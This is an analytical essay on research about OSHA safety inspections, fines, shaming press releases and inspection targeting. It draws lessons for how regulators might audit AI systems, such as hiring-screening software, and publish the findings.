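The trial is weaker evidence against inspections than it sounds. Inspectors reached about 75 percent of the firms in the inspection group, but they also visited 22 percent of the control firms for other reasons. Random assignment therefore raised a firm's chance of an inspection that year by only about 53 percentage points. If an inspection cuts claims by 9 percent, the expected gap between the groups is 0.09 × 0.53, or about 5 percent, which the trial may have been too small to detect. About 35 percent of firms in each group had been inspected or investigated the year before, so inspectors may already have dealt with the easiest problems.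 Inspections were also common in Ontario, at 15 per 1,000 workers compared with 0.5 in California, according to the Institute for Work & Health.

The consultation group is more useful for judging whether giving firms information reduces injuries. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a review, reports that about 63 percent of the firms in this group accepted the offer of a consultation, and that the consultations lasted three hours on average. If workers were being injured mainly because firms did not know how to prevent it, even a short visit might have helped. But Hogg-Johnson and colleagues list low intensity and limited participation among the possible reasons for the null result, so longer or repeated advice might do more.

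### Why two reviews disagree about penalties

*A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety* (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, 2016) kept 43 studies out of nearly 12,000 references. It found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and moderate to limited evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. An earlier Cochrane review, *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries* (2013), was much more cautious. It rated its evidence as low to very low in quality and called the effect of fines uncertain.

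The reviews disagree mainly because they graded studies differently, though they also covered somewhat different studies. Cochrane's system ranks randomized trials highest and generally starts other designs at a low rating, and only two of the 23 studies in its review were randomized. Tompa and colleagues used a "best-evidence" method, in which several reasonably good studies that agree can count as strong evidence.

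Agreement among studies is reassuring only if they have different weaknesses. Many studies of penalties share a weakness, because they compare workplaces where officers found serious violations with workplaces where they did not. Ten studies with that flaw could agree and all be wrong about the effect of the fine. The Cochrane review therefore seems closer to the truth on fines. The finding by Tompa and colleagues is still useful if read more narrowly, as evidence that injuries tend to fall after inspections that uncover and penalise serious violations.

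Newer work has not resolved the question. Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health*, combined 12 studies and found a 25 percent lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces, with an interval from 3 to 43 percent. The average means little, because the studies range from coal mines in the 1970s to trucking companies and their results differ far more than chance would produce. Some of the research in the review found that fines improved safety only when they were high. A US study found lower death rates where there were more inspections and consultations, but not where average penalties were higher. Two other studies found that firms adopted more safety measures when a consultation for managers followed the inspection.

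### Repairs that pay for themselves

Whether a firm needs a fine at all depends partly on what it gains from the repair. Watson sets this out in a simple model. Let C be the cost of a repair, δ the amount it saves the firm through fewer compensation claims and absences, F the fine and π the chance of an inspection. A firm that makes the repair now gains δ − C. A firm that waits gains or loses nothing unless an inspector comes, in which case it must make the repair and pay the fine as well. Repairing now is the better choice if

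δ − C ≥ π(δ − C − F), which simplifies to δ − C ≥ −F × π / (1 − π).

Managers misjudge the costs and benefits of repairs, or never calculate them, so some profitable repairs remain undone. An inspector who requires one of them leaves the firm better off. A perfectly informed firm would already have made every profitable repair, so an inspector could only force it to make repairs that lose money.

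The cost of protecting workers and the size of fines differ widely between two chemicals found on building sites. Employers can often protect workers from lead by having contaminated clothing laundered. Protecting them from methylene chloride, a solvent, requires expensive air filtration and monitoring. The average fines are $12 per worker for lead violations and $6,500 for methylene chloride.

To test the idea, Watson linked surprise first inspections between 2000 and 2015 to census records and compared fined plants with similar unfined ones. At plants with fines under $100 per worker, employment rose relative to unfined plants, by nearly 5 percent at its peak. At plants with higher fines, it fell by a similar amount straight after the inspection. Both effects faded within a few years. Only about 1 percent of plants normally close in a given year. Plants with low fines were about half a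 percentage point less likely to close, while those with high fines were more likely to. A similar mix of gains and losses could also explain why the California study found no overall loss of jobs.

The statistical evidence is weak. Averaged over the years after the inspection, neither employment effect is significant, nor is the rise in closures after high fines (p = 0.16). The fall in closures after low fines is borderline (p = 0.07). Watson's study also has the same problem as the Pennsylvania study. It matches plants on plant size, firm age, payroll and similar measures, but not safety, so heavily fined plants may already have been badly run and closer to failure. Employment followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

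Repair costs don't readily explain the losses at heavily fined plants either. Watson estimated these costs from the text of more than 200 OSHA standards and found that rules with higher fines were, if anything, slightly cheaper to comply with. Watson suggests that the losses come from disrupted production and a damaged reputation, and finds that heavily fined plants had to pay new recruits about 4 percent more.

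Michaels's claim that inspected employers generally save more than they pay in penalties may be right for many ordinary violations, but it is not safe to assume for serious ones.

### Who bears the cost when an AI system fails

Even in workplace safety, employers recover only part of the benefit of a repair. They may bear no more than 10 to 15 percent of the true cost of injuries, according to the Institute for Work & Health. Compensation is also often capped. Watson calculates that a permanently blinded worker in Massachusetts is entitled to a lump sum of about $185,000. Still, some injuries are expensive enough that even a small share of their cost makes a repair worthwhile.

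With AI, the organisation often bears a smaller share of the harm. Suppose an employer's screening software wrongly marks down applicants who took time off for illness. Those applicants lose the chance of a job, but the employer still fills its vacancies and may never find out about the error. In Watson's terms, δ is close to zero, so even a well-informed employer has no financial reason to fix the software unless the expected penalty exceeds the cost of fixing it. Watson similarly warns that the findings may not carry over to environmental or workers' rights rules, where compliance does less to cut a firm's costs.

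An audit that ends in a report informs the organisation and may get some attention from its managers. If nothing obliges the organisation to act, whether it does depends on its own reasons, which are weakest when the harm falls on outsiders. Such an audit may therefore achieve less than a safety inspection, which comes with a legal duty to fix the hazards found.

This argument rests on incentives, and the workplace evidence can't confirm it. The closest workplace equivalent to an audit that doesn't require the employer to fix anything is a safety consultation. In Ontario, consultations made no measurable difference, but neither did inspections. In Washington, claims at fixed sites fell sharply after consultations, but mostly among employers who had asked for help.

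Some AI failures do cost the organisation money. A shop whose chatbot promises customers the wrong discount has good reason to correct it once someone points it out, and a developer whose model leaks clients' data will lose clients. An auditor's report may be enough to get faults like these fixed. A regulator with few enforcement staff could focus its repair deadlines and fines on faults like the one in the screening software, where the people harmed are neither customers nor employees and have no easy way to make the organisation pay.

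## Effects on workplaces that were not inspected

An inspection programme can do far more good if it also improves safety at workplaces that inspectors don't visit. Suppose each inspection cut serious injuries by 9 percent for five years, but only at the workplace inspected, and inspectors never visited the same place twice. Inspectors reach less than 1 percent of workplaces a year, so fewer than 5 percent would benefit at any one time, and the national total of serious injuries would fall by less than half a percent. The true figure would be a little higher because inspectors tend to visit dangerous sites, but it would still be small.

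### The threat of an inspection

Johnson and colleagues couldn't measure the threat effect with the SST lottery, so they looked for it at the cutoffs for the lists, where the chance of an inspection jumped by about 31 percentage points. To separate the effect of the threat from that of a visit, they left out every workplace that OSHA had drawn for inspection and compared the remaining workplaces above the cutoff with those below it. The workplaces above the cutoff had been at much greater risk of an inspection but had not had one.

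The threat of inspection alone does not appear to have made managers more careful. At the primary cutoff, there was no difference in serious injuries the next year between the passed-over factories and those just below the cutoff. At the secondary cutoff, the passed-over factories had 3 percent fewer, which is well within the range of chance.

These estimates do not rule out a modest effect. The 95 percent interval at the primary cutoff runs from about 11 percent fewer injuries to 12 percent more. A third comparison is more precise and makes a drop of more than about 4 percent unlikely. But it covers only area offices that never started their secondary list, so a manager who knew the local office's habits would have had little reason to fear an inspection.

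Johnson and colleagues also checked whether employers had adjusted their injury reports to stay off the lists. If many managers who knew the cutoff had, for example, reported a rate of 11.1 as 10.9, workplaces would have clustered just below it. Neither Johnson and colleagues nor Li and Singleton found such a cluster.

Managers would have struggled to do this even if they had wanted to. OSHA used injury rates from two years earlier and usually changed the cutoffs each year. A workplace needed a DART rate above 14 to get on the primary list in 2002, but 12 was enough in 2006 and 11 in 2008. From 2009, the cutoffs also differed by industry. OSHA also did not publish the lists, so a factory manager in 2008 would have had no easy way to know that the chance of an inspection had just risen.

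The test therefore shows that workplaces did not respond to a threat that few of them could have perceived. That was enough for the researchers, who wanted to check whether OSHA could redirect inspections under a similar programme without changing behaviour at uninspected sites. It is weak evidence about a programme that tells employers which side of the cutoff they are on. It also cannot detect any caution that comes simply from OSHA's existence, because workplaces on both sides of the cutoff would share it.

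Some evidence suggests that employers react to a threat they can see. *Regulation enforcement* examined separate increases in penalties and inspections at mines between 2004 and 2009. Mines did not become safer when only penalties rose, but they had significantly fewer accidents when inspections also became more frequent. More frequent inspections are hard for a mine operator to miss, while a higher fine is easy to ignore until an inspector imposes it.

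### Sister plants

A firm that owns several plants usually learns when one of them is inspected, even if nobody else does. In *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*, a report to the Labor Department, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2017) used the SST lottery to test whether inspecting one plant makes the firm's other plants safer.

A firm with careless management will have more plants on OSHA's lists, so its plants will have both more inspected sisters and more injuries. Simply comparing plants with many inspected sisters to plants with few would therefore confuse the effect of inspections with the effect of management. To avoid this, the researchers calculated how many of each plant's sisters OSHA should have drawn on average. Suppose two sisters are on the lists, one in an area where the office drew 25 percent of its list and one where the office drew 75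 percent. The expected number is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The actual number could be zero, one or two, and any difference from one is due to chance. The researchers then compared plants that had more sisters drawn than expected with plants that had fewer.

For each additional sister plant drawn for inspection in the previous four years, a plant had 0.029 fewer serious injuries per 100 full-time workers. Each draw led to only 0.57 extra inspections, so the effect per inspection was 0.029 / 0.57, or about 0.05. That is 2.2 percent of the average rate of 2.3. The effect was larger for plants close together. Inspecting a sister plant in the same OSHA region (there are ten nationwide) lowered the rate by 7.7 percent. The estimate for plants under the same area office was 12.5 percent, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13).

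These percentages are smaller than the 9 percent at the inspected plant, but a firm may have many sister plants. Suppose OSHA inspects the stamping factory, the same firm owns ten other plants, and each of the eleven has 200 full-time workers. Without an inspection, the factory would have 6.5 serious injuries per 100 workers a year, and the sister plants would have the average rate of 2.3.

| | Serious injuries a year without the inspection | Reduction | Injuries prevented a year |
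|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected factory | 13 | 9% | 1.2 |
| One sister plant | 4.6 | 2.2% | 0.1 |
| All ten sister plants | 46 | 2.2% | 1.0 |

The inspection prevents almost as many injuries at the ten sister plants combined as at the factory. If the sister plants were as dangerous as the factory, the inspection would prevent about 2.9 injuries a year at them, more than twice the direct effect. If they were all in the factory's region, where the estimate is 7.7 percent, the total would be about 3.5 even at the lower injury rate.

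The example assumes that every sister responds by the average amount and that the two effects last equally long, though the studies measured them over four years for the sisters and five for the inspected plant. It also assumes that the sisters resemble the plants in the study, which were in hazardous industries and mostly had at least 40 employees. A firm's sales offices, for example, would have few injuries to prevent. The 2.2 percent estimate has an interval from about 0.5 to 3.9 percent, so the total for the ten sisters could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.8 injuries a year. And because the average plant in the study had about three inspected sisters, the estimate mostly describes the effect of one more inspection in a firm that has already had several. A firm's first inspection could have a larger or smaller effect.

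It is less clear how the improvement spreads. Johnson and colleagues found no sign that the effect was stronger between plants in the same industry, as we would expect if sister plants were copying good designs for machine guards, since plants in the same industry use similar machines. Head office might order a safety review at every plant, or a regional manager who has dealt with one inspection might become stricter at the other plants nearby.

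Managers of sister plants also have a reason to fear inspections and fines. Under an OSHA programme that began in 2003, a violation likely to cause serious harm at one plant could give the firm's other plants higher priority for inspection. OSHA can also treat a violation as a "repeat", which usually means a larger fine, if it cited another of the firm's sites under the same standard in the previous three years. So the spillover within firms may partly be a threat effect, with managers responding to risks they know about.

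A study of pollution rules in Texas suggests that this kind of threat can be powerful. The state's environmental regulator gives each plant one score for its own record and another for the record of all its owner's plants, and inspects plants with bad scores more often. In *Dynamic Regulation with Firm Linkages*, Leisten and Vreugdenhil (2026) used data on 7,379 plants to model how owners respond. They then simulated extra inspections that raised plants' chance of a visit by an average of 10 percentage points. For firms with several plants, basing the extra inspections on each plant's own record cut the estimated social cost of pollution by 55 percent compared with ignoring records, while basing them on the record of all the owner's plants cut it by 76 percent.

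In the model, 68 of those 76 points come from owners taking more care because a violation at one plant would bring inspectors to the others. Only 9 points come from the regulator getting better at finding bad plants. These are simulations, and the larger effect depends partly on owners believing that the regulator will stick to its rule. But the results are consistent with the OSHA findings, and they give a regulator a reason to tell firms that it links their sites.

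### Other firms nearby

A factory and its local competitor don't share a head office that could pass on news of an inspection. Johnson and colleagues used the same method to look for effects on workplaces in the same industry and area as an inspected one, whoever owned them. They defined the area as either a zip code or a local labour market, and the industry either broadly or narrowly. None of the four estimates was statistically significant.

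The study did not detect an effect across firms, but its data could not rule out a useful one. All four estimates show fewer injuries, by about 4 to 6 percent, compared with 2.2 percent for sister plants nationwide. The most precise estimate has an interval from 11 percent fewer injuries to 3 percent more. The researchers conclude that any effect across firms is probably much smaller than the effect within them, but their estimates don't establish that.

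There is still good reason to expect inspections to have little effect on uninspected workplaces. Most inspections get little publicity, and a competitor that never hears about an inspection can't respond to it.

### Press releases about large fines

OSHA tried to change that in 2009. David Michaels, who became its head that year, described the approach as "regulation by shaming". Under the new policy, regional offices were supposed to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in three of the ten regions. About 1 percent of inspections led to fines that large. The releases named the employer, described the violations and went to local newspapers and trade publications. When OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 in April 2009, the story appeared in the local paper the same day.

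Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, counted the violations that OSHA found over the next three years at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres of a fined employer. He compared the counts around employers fined just above the cutoff with those around employers fined just below it. OSHA never announced the cutoff, so employers had no reason to negotiate their fines down to just below it, and fines did not cluster there.

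OSHA only loosely followed its rule of issuing press releases for fines above a cutoff. According to the online appendix to *Regulation by Shaming*, crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Nearby workplaces had 0.40 fewer violations per inspection when the fine was just above the cutoff rather than just below it. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the estimated effect of a press release, about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection. The average was 2.3, so this is the 73 percent drop in violations that the paper reports as its headline result.

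The drop is probably real, but 73 percent is a rough estimate, with an interval that starts at about 19 percent. The effect weakens with distance. Violations fell by about 37 percent among all workplaces within 10 kilometres and by 30 percent among those within 50 kilometres.

OSHA finds violations only where it inspects. If a press release prevents accidents and complaints, it also changes which workplaces OSHA visits afterwards. Johnson therefore repeated the analysis using only planned inspections. Fines at nearby workplaces were about 43 percent lower after a press release, close to the 45 percent for all inspections, though the result for planned inspections is only borderline significant (p = 0.07).

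Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, doubted the findings in an interview for Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020). He argued that too many other things affect safety for anyone to credit a press release, and that the effect would be short-lived. The cutoff largely addresses the first objection, because other influences on safety should be much the same on both sides of it. On the second, nearby workplaces still had about half a violation fewer per inspection in the third year, a reduction at least as large as in the first six months, although the estimates for single periods are imprecise.

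### One press release and 210 inspections

Johnson's best-known claim is that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. Johnson explained the calculation to Safety+Health. In the three years after a typical press release, OSHA makes about 311 inspections of workplaces in the same industry within 50 kilometres, and finds 30 percent fewer violations than it otherwise would. An earlier study had found that inspecting a workplace leads to 48 percent fewer violations at its next inspection. So the press release is worth roughly

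311 × 0.30 / 0.48 ≈ 194 inspections,

which is close to 210, and rounding in the inputs may explain the rest.

The number is much less certain than it sounds. The interval around the 30 percent estimate is about 8 to 52 percent, which alone would put the number between 50 and 340 inspections. In an earlier draft of the paper, Johnson (2017) gave a conservative figure of "at least 40". The draft also quotes a range of 28 to 48 percent for the effect of an inspection, and using 28 percent would raise the number to more than 300.

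Even the low figures suggest that a press release is good value, since it costs very little to write. But press releases can't replace inspections, because OSHA had nothing to publicise until an officer had visited a workplace and found serious violations. The calculation also compares violations, not injuries. Johnson found that workplaces near publicised ones had fewer inspections triggered by serious accidents, but this doesn't support a ratio of 210 to 1 for injuries.

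OSHA gave up the policy in 2017, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020). It still issued press releases, but the number fell from a few dozen a month to four or five, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's interview *Matthew Johnson on Regulation by Shaming*.

### Who can make an employer pay

One reason employers might respond to news of someone else's fine is that they learn which rules OSHA cares about and fix those hazards. Johnson tested this by separating violations of the standards named in the press release from all other violations. Both fell by 0.22 per inspection. Violations of the named standards started from a lower level, so they fell by a larger percentage (25 percent, compared with 15 percent for the others). Some employers may have used the press release as a checklist, but much of the improvement was in violations it did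 not mention.

Employers might also fear how their own workers would use the publicity. In both the 2017 draft and the published version, Johnson found that compliance improved only in areas where unions were strong. In counties where unions were common, a press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations per inspection at workplaces within 10 kilometres. Where unions were uncommon, the effect was almost exactly zero. Johnson found the same contrast between states with and without "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions by barring contracts that require workers to pay union fees.

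The American Economic Association's summary, *Regulation by shaming* (2020), goes further and reports that injuries also fell where unions were strong. The evidence in the published appendix is less clear. Accident-triggered inspections fell in strongly unionised counties, but the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.14), and the evidence from states without right-to-work laws is only slightly stronger (p = 0.06). Insurance Journal describes the effect as occurring in unionised workplaces, but Johnson's draft found it in strongly unionised areas, whether or not the workplace itself had a union.

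Unions may not be the whole explanation, since places with strong unions differ from other places in many ways. Still, the pattern fits the idea that publicity improves safety when someone can use it to put pressure on employers. Workers who read about dangerous conditions at a nearby plant can demand repairs at their own, and their employer is more likely to listen if they can organise. Customers can also apply pressure. Johnson told Corporate Crime Reporter that Starbucks dropped a supplier after a press release about the supplier's safety violations.

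For a press release to affect other workplaces, people also have to see the news. The effect was larger where the main newspaper was a small local one, and small papers were more likely to run the story.

Publicity can fail when nobody acts on it. From 2011, the US Department of Education published yearly lists of the colleges whose prices had risen most. Baker's *Name and Shame* compared colleges just above and just below the threshold for being listed and found no consistent effect on prices. Being listed carried no penalty and had no consistent effect on enrolment either. Baker studied the colleges that were named, not their competitors, but competitors would have had even less reason to worry.

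Fining one plant can also deter violations at others. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied American pulp and paper mills and found that one additional fine for water pollution cut violations across the state by about two thirds in the following year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined one. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect.

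These results suggest that other organisations respond when they learn about an enforcement action and believe that someone could penalise them for the same behaviour. SST listings met neither condition, because nobody knew about them. Sister plants heard about inspections through their own firm and could face tougher treatment from OSHA. Competitors usually heard about an inspection only if a newspaper reported it, and then their workers' bargaining power seems to have affected their response.

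This explanation relies on comparing studies that differ in other ways. The press-release study mostly measured violations, while the lottery studies measured injuries, and violations are easier to reduce. A $40,000 fine is also far more alarming than a routine visit. Nobody has run the direct test, which would be to randomly publicise some inspections and keep others quiet.

### Publishing the results of AI audits

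Suppose a regulator audits an employer whose screening software marks down applicants for past illness, orders it to fix the problem and fines it. If the audit stays confidential, it probably helps only that employer's applicants. Fifty other employers may be using the same product with the same settings, and they have no reason to check it.

If the regulator publishes the result, other employers that use the same hiring software learn that the fault exists and can cost them money. They can ask the vendor for a correction or switch to a competitor. Rejected applicants can complain or sue. If an audit regime can reach only a small share of deployers, these reactions could easily matter more than the repair at the audited employer.

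The workplace evidence gives some guidance on what to publish about AI audits. OSHA's press releases named the employer, described the violations and stated the fine. An annual report saying that 12 percent of audited systems had "fairness issues" would include none of these details, and no employer would feel that it might be next. The audience also matters, because a notice on a regulator's website may reach almost nobody, while a story in a magazine for personnel managers would reach many of the people who choose screening software.

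Publishing findings is likely to achieve least where the people harmed have no leverage. Job applicants are scattered and rarely have a union, so they are more like workers in the counties where press releases had no effect. In such cases a regulator should publish a penalty along with the finding, because embarrassment alone may not deter other deployers.

Publishing everything an audit finds could cause two problems. Details of how to get round a model's safeguards would help people who want to misuse it, and organisations may show auditors less if they expect the findings to become public. A regulator can deal with the first problem by publishing the type of fault and the penalty immediately and withholding the technical details until the developer has fixed the fault. The second problem is harder to solve, and the OSHA studies are of little help because an employer can't hide an unguarded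 machine as easily as a company can withhold a test result.

The timing of publicity involves a similar trade-off. OSHA issued and announced the poultry plant's fine on the same day, before the employer could contest it. Quick publication makes a better news story, but it will sometimes shame an organisation for a finding that is later withdrawn. A regulator could reduce the harm by saying clearly that a finding is provisional and giving any correction the same publicity.

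### One product's audit and a developer's other products

Confidentiality matters less for effects within a company. Sister plants improved after SST inspections that OSHA had not publicised, so a developer may change its other products after a confidential audit of one of them. How much it changes them probably depends on what the products have in common.

If an auditor finds a fault in the underlying model and the developer retrains it, every product built on the new version gets the correction, which is a much more direct link than any between two factories. But the developer might instead add a filter to the audited product, which is usually quicker, and leave the fault in the others. Any further checks then depend on its managers, as they did in the workplace studies. The effect was stronger between plants in the same region, which hints that shared management matters. If so, an audit's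 effects would spread more readily between products run by one team than between distant parts of a large company. This is a guess based on imprecise estimates from factories.

A regulator could announce that a serious finding in one product will bring forward audits of the developer's other products, and that it will treat the same fault in any of them as a repeat violation. The Texas simulations suggest that most of the benefit of this rule would come from developers checking their other products before an auditor arrives. The plants in those simulations included petrol stations and dry cleaners, often with a single owner in charge of compliance. A large AI developer is more complicated, and the threat will work only if the people who decide what gets fixed know about it.

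## Choosing targets by past record, by prediction or by lot

OSHA's target lists had no measurable effect on workplaces that inspectors didn't visit, so the lists' benefit depended heavily on which workplaces they did visit. An agency can choose workplaces by their past injury rate, by the number of injuries it expects there, by the number of injuries it expects an inspection to prevent, or by lottery.

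Suppose a local office oversees seven workplaces and has time to inspect two. The figures below are invented, and the office would need a statistical model to produce the last two columns.

| Workplace | Workers | Serious injuries per 100 workers last year | Predicted injuries next year without a visit | Predicted reduction from a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sawmill | 50 | 12.0 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Foundry | 150 | 9.0 | 12 | 1.5 |
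| Stamping factory | 200 | 8.0 | 13 | 1.2 |
| Nursing home | 250 | 6.0 | 15 | 2.0 |
| Warehouse | 600 | 5.0 | 30 | 0.8 |
| Bakery | 80 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Print shop | 40 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.1 |

- **Highest past rate.** The office visits the sawmill and the foundry and prevents 1.8 injuries. The sawmill had an unlucky year and would have improved anyway, so the visit there achieves little.
- **Highest predicted injuries.** The office visits the warehouse and the nursing home and prevents 2.8 injuries. The warehouse has a modest injury rate but a lot of workers. It also has its own safety staff, who have already dealt with most of what an officer would notice.
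- **Largest predicted reduction.** The office visits the nursing home and the foundry and prevents 3.5 injuries.
- **Lottery.** Any two workplaces may come up. On average the visits prevent 1.7 injuries.

Choosing by predicted reduction always comes out best in a table like this, because we assume the forecasts are correct. A real agency has to find out whether it can forecast the effect of a visit at all.

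OSHA's SST programme combined a past-rate rule, based on a single year's injuries, with a lottery.

### Forecasting the effect of a visit

Johnson and colleagues used the records of that lottery to estimate what OSHA would have achieved with other rules. Their method has five steps:

1. They split the lottery sample at random into a training half and a held-out half.
2. Using only the undrawn workplaces in the training half, they built a model of how many serious injuries a workplace would have if OSHA did not draw it. They used a Super Learner, which runs several prediction methods and gives more weight to those that predict best.
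3. Using both drawn and undrawn workplaces in the training half, they built a second model, called a causal forest, of how much being drawn changes injuries. The forest is a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts workplaces into groups by features such as size and industry, and looks for groups in which the gap between drawn and undrawn workplaces is unusually large or small.
4. They applied both models to the held-out half and marked the workplaces that each targeting rule would have selected.
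5. Among the marked workplaces, they compared those that OSHA had drawn with those it had passed over. The lottery had separated the two, so the difference in injuries estimates what inspections achieve under that rule.

They repeated this for 250 random splits and took the median result. To get a total for the whole programme, they multiplied the average effect by the number of workplaces the rule would have selected from the full SST lists. This assumes that listed workplaces outside the lottery would have responded the same way.

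The researchers measured the effect in the held-out half of the data to guard against luck. A forest that searches thousands of possible groups will find some in which the workplaces drawn for inspection had fewer injuries for a few years by chance. If the researchers had measured the effect in the data used to build the forest, they would have counted that luck as a benefit of inspection. It is unlikely to recur in other workplaces.

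The models used about 30 facts on each workplace, including its injuries in earlier years, its working hours, its industry's injury rate, any recent complaint inspection, and a credit score. The injury forecasts were good, accounting for 68 percent of the variation in injuries among workplaces not drawn for inspection in the held-out half of the data. Researchers can check the forecasts of a visit's effect only by comparing groups of workplaces, because nobody can observe the same workplace both with and without a visit.

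### Twice as many injuries prevented

Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the main results. With the same number of inspections, OSHA would have prevented 2.2 times as many injuries as SST did by choosing the workplaces where inspections had the largest estimated effects, and 2.1 times as many by choosing those with the most predicted injuries. Choosing the workplaces with the most injuries over the previous four years, which takes no machine learning, would have prevented 1.9 times as many.

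Johnson and colleagues estimate the gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over the decade they studied. At about $53,500 per serious injury, that is worth roughly $850 million, the figure in their published abstract.

The simple four-year rule captures three quarters of the extra benefit (0.9 of a possible 1.2). One reason is that a single unlucky year counts for less in a longer record. As Conversable Economist points out, a firm that has one bad episode every 20 years and quickly corrects it can top a list based on a single year, and an inspector will find little to do there.

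Workplace size probably matters too. SST ranked workplaces by injuries per 100 workers, while the model forecasts the total number of injuries, and the four-year rule seems to use totals as well. If a visit prevents about 9 percent of injuries everywhere, it prevents 2.7 at a warehouse with 30 expected injuries and 0.3 at a sawmill with three. A constant percentage would also explain why forecasting injuries works nearly as well as forecasting the effect of a visit.

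The ranking of the two machine-learning rules is too uncertain to rely on. It reversed when Johnson and colleagues looked only at the lists for 2007 to 2010. On those lists, being drawn for inspection prevented 0.8 to 1.0 serious injuries a year at the workplaces with the highest predicted injuries, and 0.6 to 0.7 at those with the largest estimated effects. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.3 or more, so the difference could be due to chance.

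The estimated overall gain has also changed as the researchers revised their methods. In a 2017 conference abstract, Johnson and colleagues estimated that better targeting would prevent 66 percent more injuries. In their 2019 working paper, they estimated that it would prevent more than twice as many, a gain worth over $1 billion. The published estimate is slightly lower. The gain is substantial in every version, but "twice" is best treated as approximate.

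A fair test also has to use only what OSHA could have known at the time, so the researchers trained the models on the 2001 to 2006 lists and applied them to the 2007 to 2010 lists. They describe the benefits as similar to those from models trained on all the years. The table's heading and note conflict on which estimates belong to which models. If the heading is right, the restriction made the estimated effect 18 percent smaller for predicted injuries and 11 percent smaller for the causal forest. If the note is right, it made both slightly larger. Either difference is well within the margin of error. The test may still slightly overstate the benefits, because the outcome is an average over five years. For a workplace on the 2006 list, that average runs to 2010, so OSHA could not have known it when it drew up the 2007 list.

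The comparison has two other limits. First, it holds the number of inspections constant. A warehouse with 600 workers probably takes longer to inspect than a sawmill with 50, so the same budget might cover fewer inspections under the new rules. Second, it only reassigns inspections among workplaces on the SST lists, so it doesn't measure what better targeting would achieve across the whole economy.

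### The lottery that made the forecasts possible

If OSHA had always inspected the workplaces with the highest injury rates instead of using a lottery, it would have had many records of inspected foundries with high rates but hardly any of similar foundries it had not inspected. Any it skipped would probably have been unusual. An officer might have skipped one, for example, because it had just replaced its old machines. The estimates from a causal forest trained on those records would have reflected the officers' choices as much as the effect of their visits.

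The lottery provided a comparison group of thousands of dangerous workplaces that OSHA had passed over by chance. If an agency had followed the best possible rule from the start, with no random selection, it could not have shown that the rule was the best.

Evidence of this kind also goes out of date. Gray and Mendeloff found that inspections with penalties clearly reduced manufacturing injuries in 1979–85 but had no statistically significant overall effect in 1992–98. The SST estimates come from lists drawn up between 2001 and 2010, and industries, machines and inspection methods have changed since. An agency that builds a model from one lottery and then stops drawing lots will have no good way to notice when the model stops working.

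### What visits to suspects can't reveal

An agency that inspects only the sites it finds most suspicious can't tell from its inspection records how much better than chance its choices are. An agency with 10,000 sites and time for 1,000 visits might find serious violations at 600 of the 1,000 sites it flags, a hit rate of 60 percent. If 5 percent of the other 9,000 sites also have serious violations, it has missed 450 sites, but if 50 percent do, it has missed 4,500 and its method of flagging is barely better than chance.

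The problem gets worse if the agency trains a model on those records, because the model learns to identify offenders from the sites that officers already suspected. It then recommends more sites of the same kind, officers find more violations there, and the model appears to be right. It may never recommend a type of workplace that nobody suspected in the first year.

In the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, Adam Finkel, a former OSHA official, described two kinds of error in targeting inspections by injury rate. The method led OSHA to many "sheep in wolves' clothing", firms that had high rates but complied fully with the rules. It also missed dangerous firms that reported their injuries inaccurately or whose hazards had not yet hurt anyone. Illness from exposure to a toxic chemical, for instance, may not appear in an injury log for decades.

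Finkel's team looked for better warning signs in other agencies' records. Judged by OSHA's penalties, conditions were more than five times as severe at sites that had broken environmental rules most or all of the time as at sites that the Environmental Protection Agency had never inspected. This result is promising, but it covers only workplaces that OSHA had chosen to inspect. Sites that environmental inspectors visit are also likely to be in heavier industry, where a safety inspector would expect more hazards anyway.

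A reserved random share is a fixed part of the inspection budget that the agency assigns by lot. In the example, the agency could spend 900 visits on flagged sites and 100 on sites drawn at random from the other 9,000. If five of those 100 have serious violations, the agency can estimate that about 450 of the 9,000 do, since each site drawn represents 90. The estimate is rough, with an interval from about 150 to 1,000, but it easily rules out 4,500. Officers would find about 55 fewer violators that year, because they would miss 60 at the 100 flagged sites they no longer visit and find only five at the randomly drawn sites.

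Random visits to unflagged sites show how many offenders the agency misses, but to learn what a visit achieves at a flagged site, the agency also has to leave out some flagged sites at random. In the example, it could choose the 900 sites to visit by lot from the 1,000 flagged and track injuries at the other 100. If the agency can't visit all 1,000 anyway, the lottery doesn't reduce protection overall and only determines which sites wait. The agency should still send an officer at once if it learns of an imminent danger at one of the sites left out.

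Measuring the effect of inspections takes far more sites than measuring violations. With 100 sites left out, the agency would need to pool many years of data to detect a 9 percent fall in injuries. The SST estimates are imprecise even with more than 16,000 listings.

OSHA already uses random selection to check its targeting data. During SST it compared a random sample of employers' survey answers with their injury logs, and Johnson and colleagues report that these checks found little misreporting. A vendor's summary of the current SST programme, TRDSF's *OSHA's Updated Site-Specific Targeting Program Heightens Inspection Risks for Non-Compliant Sites*, describes random inspections of workplaces that report very low injury rates, and possible random checks on those that file no report. Such visits are one of the few ways to catch the firms Finkel worried about, whose false records make them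 look safe.

### When inspectors choose for themselves

Many regulators let officials decide whom to inspect instead of using a formula or a lottery. An experiment in India suggests that this can work much better than visiting everyone equally.

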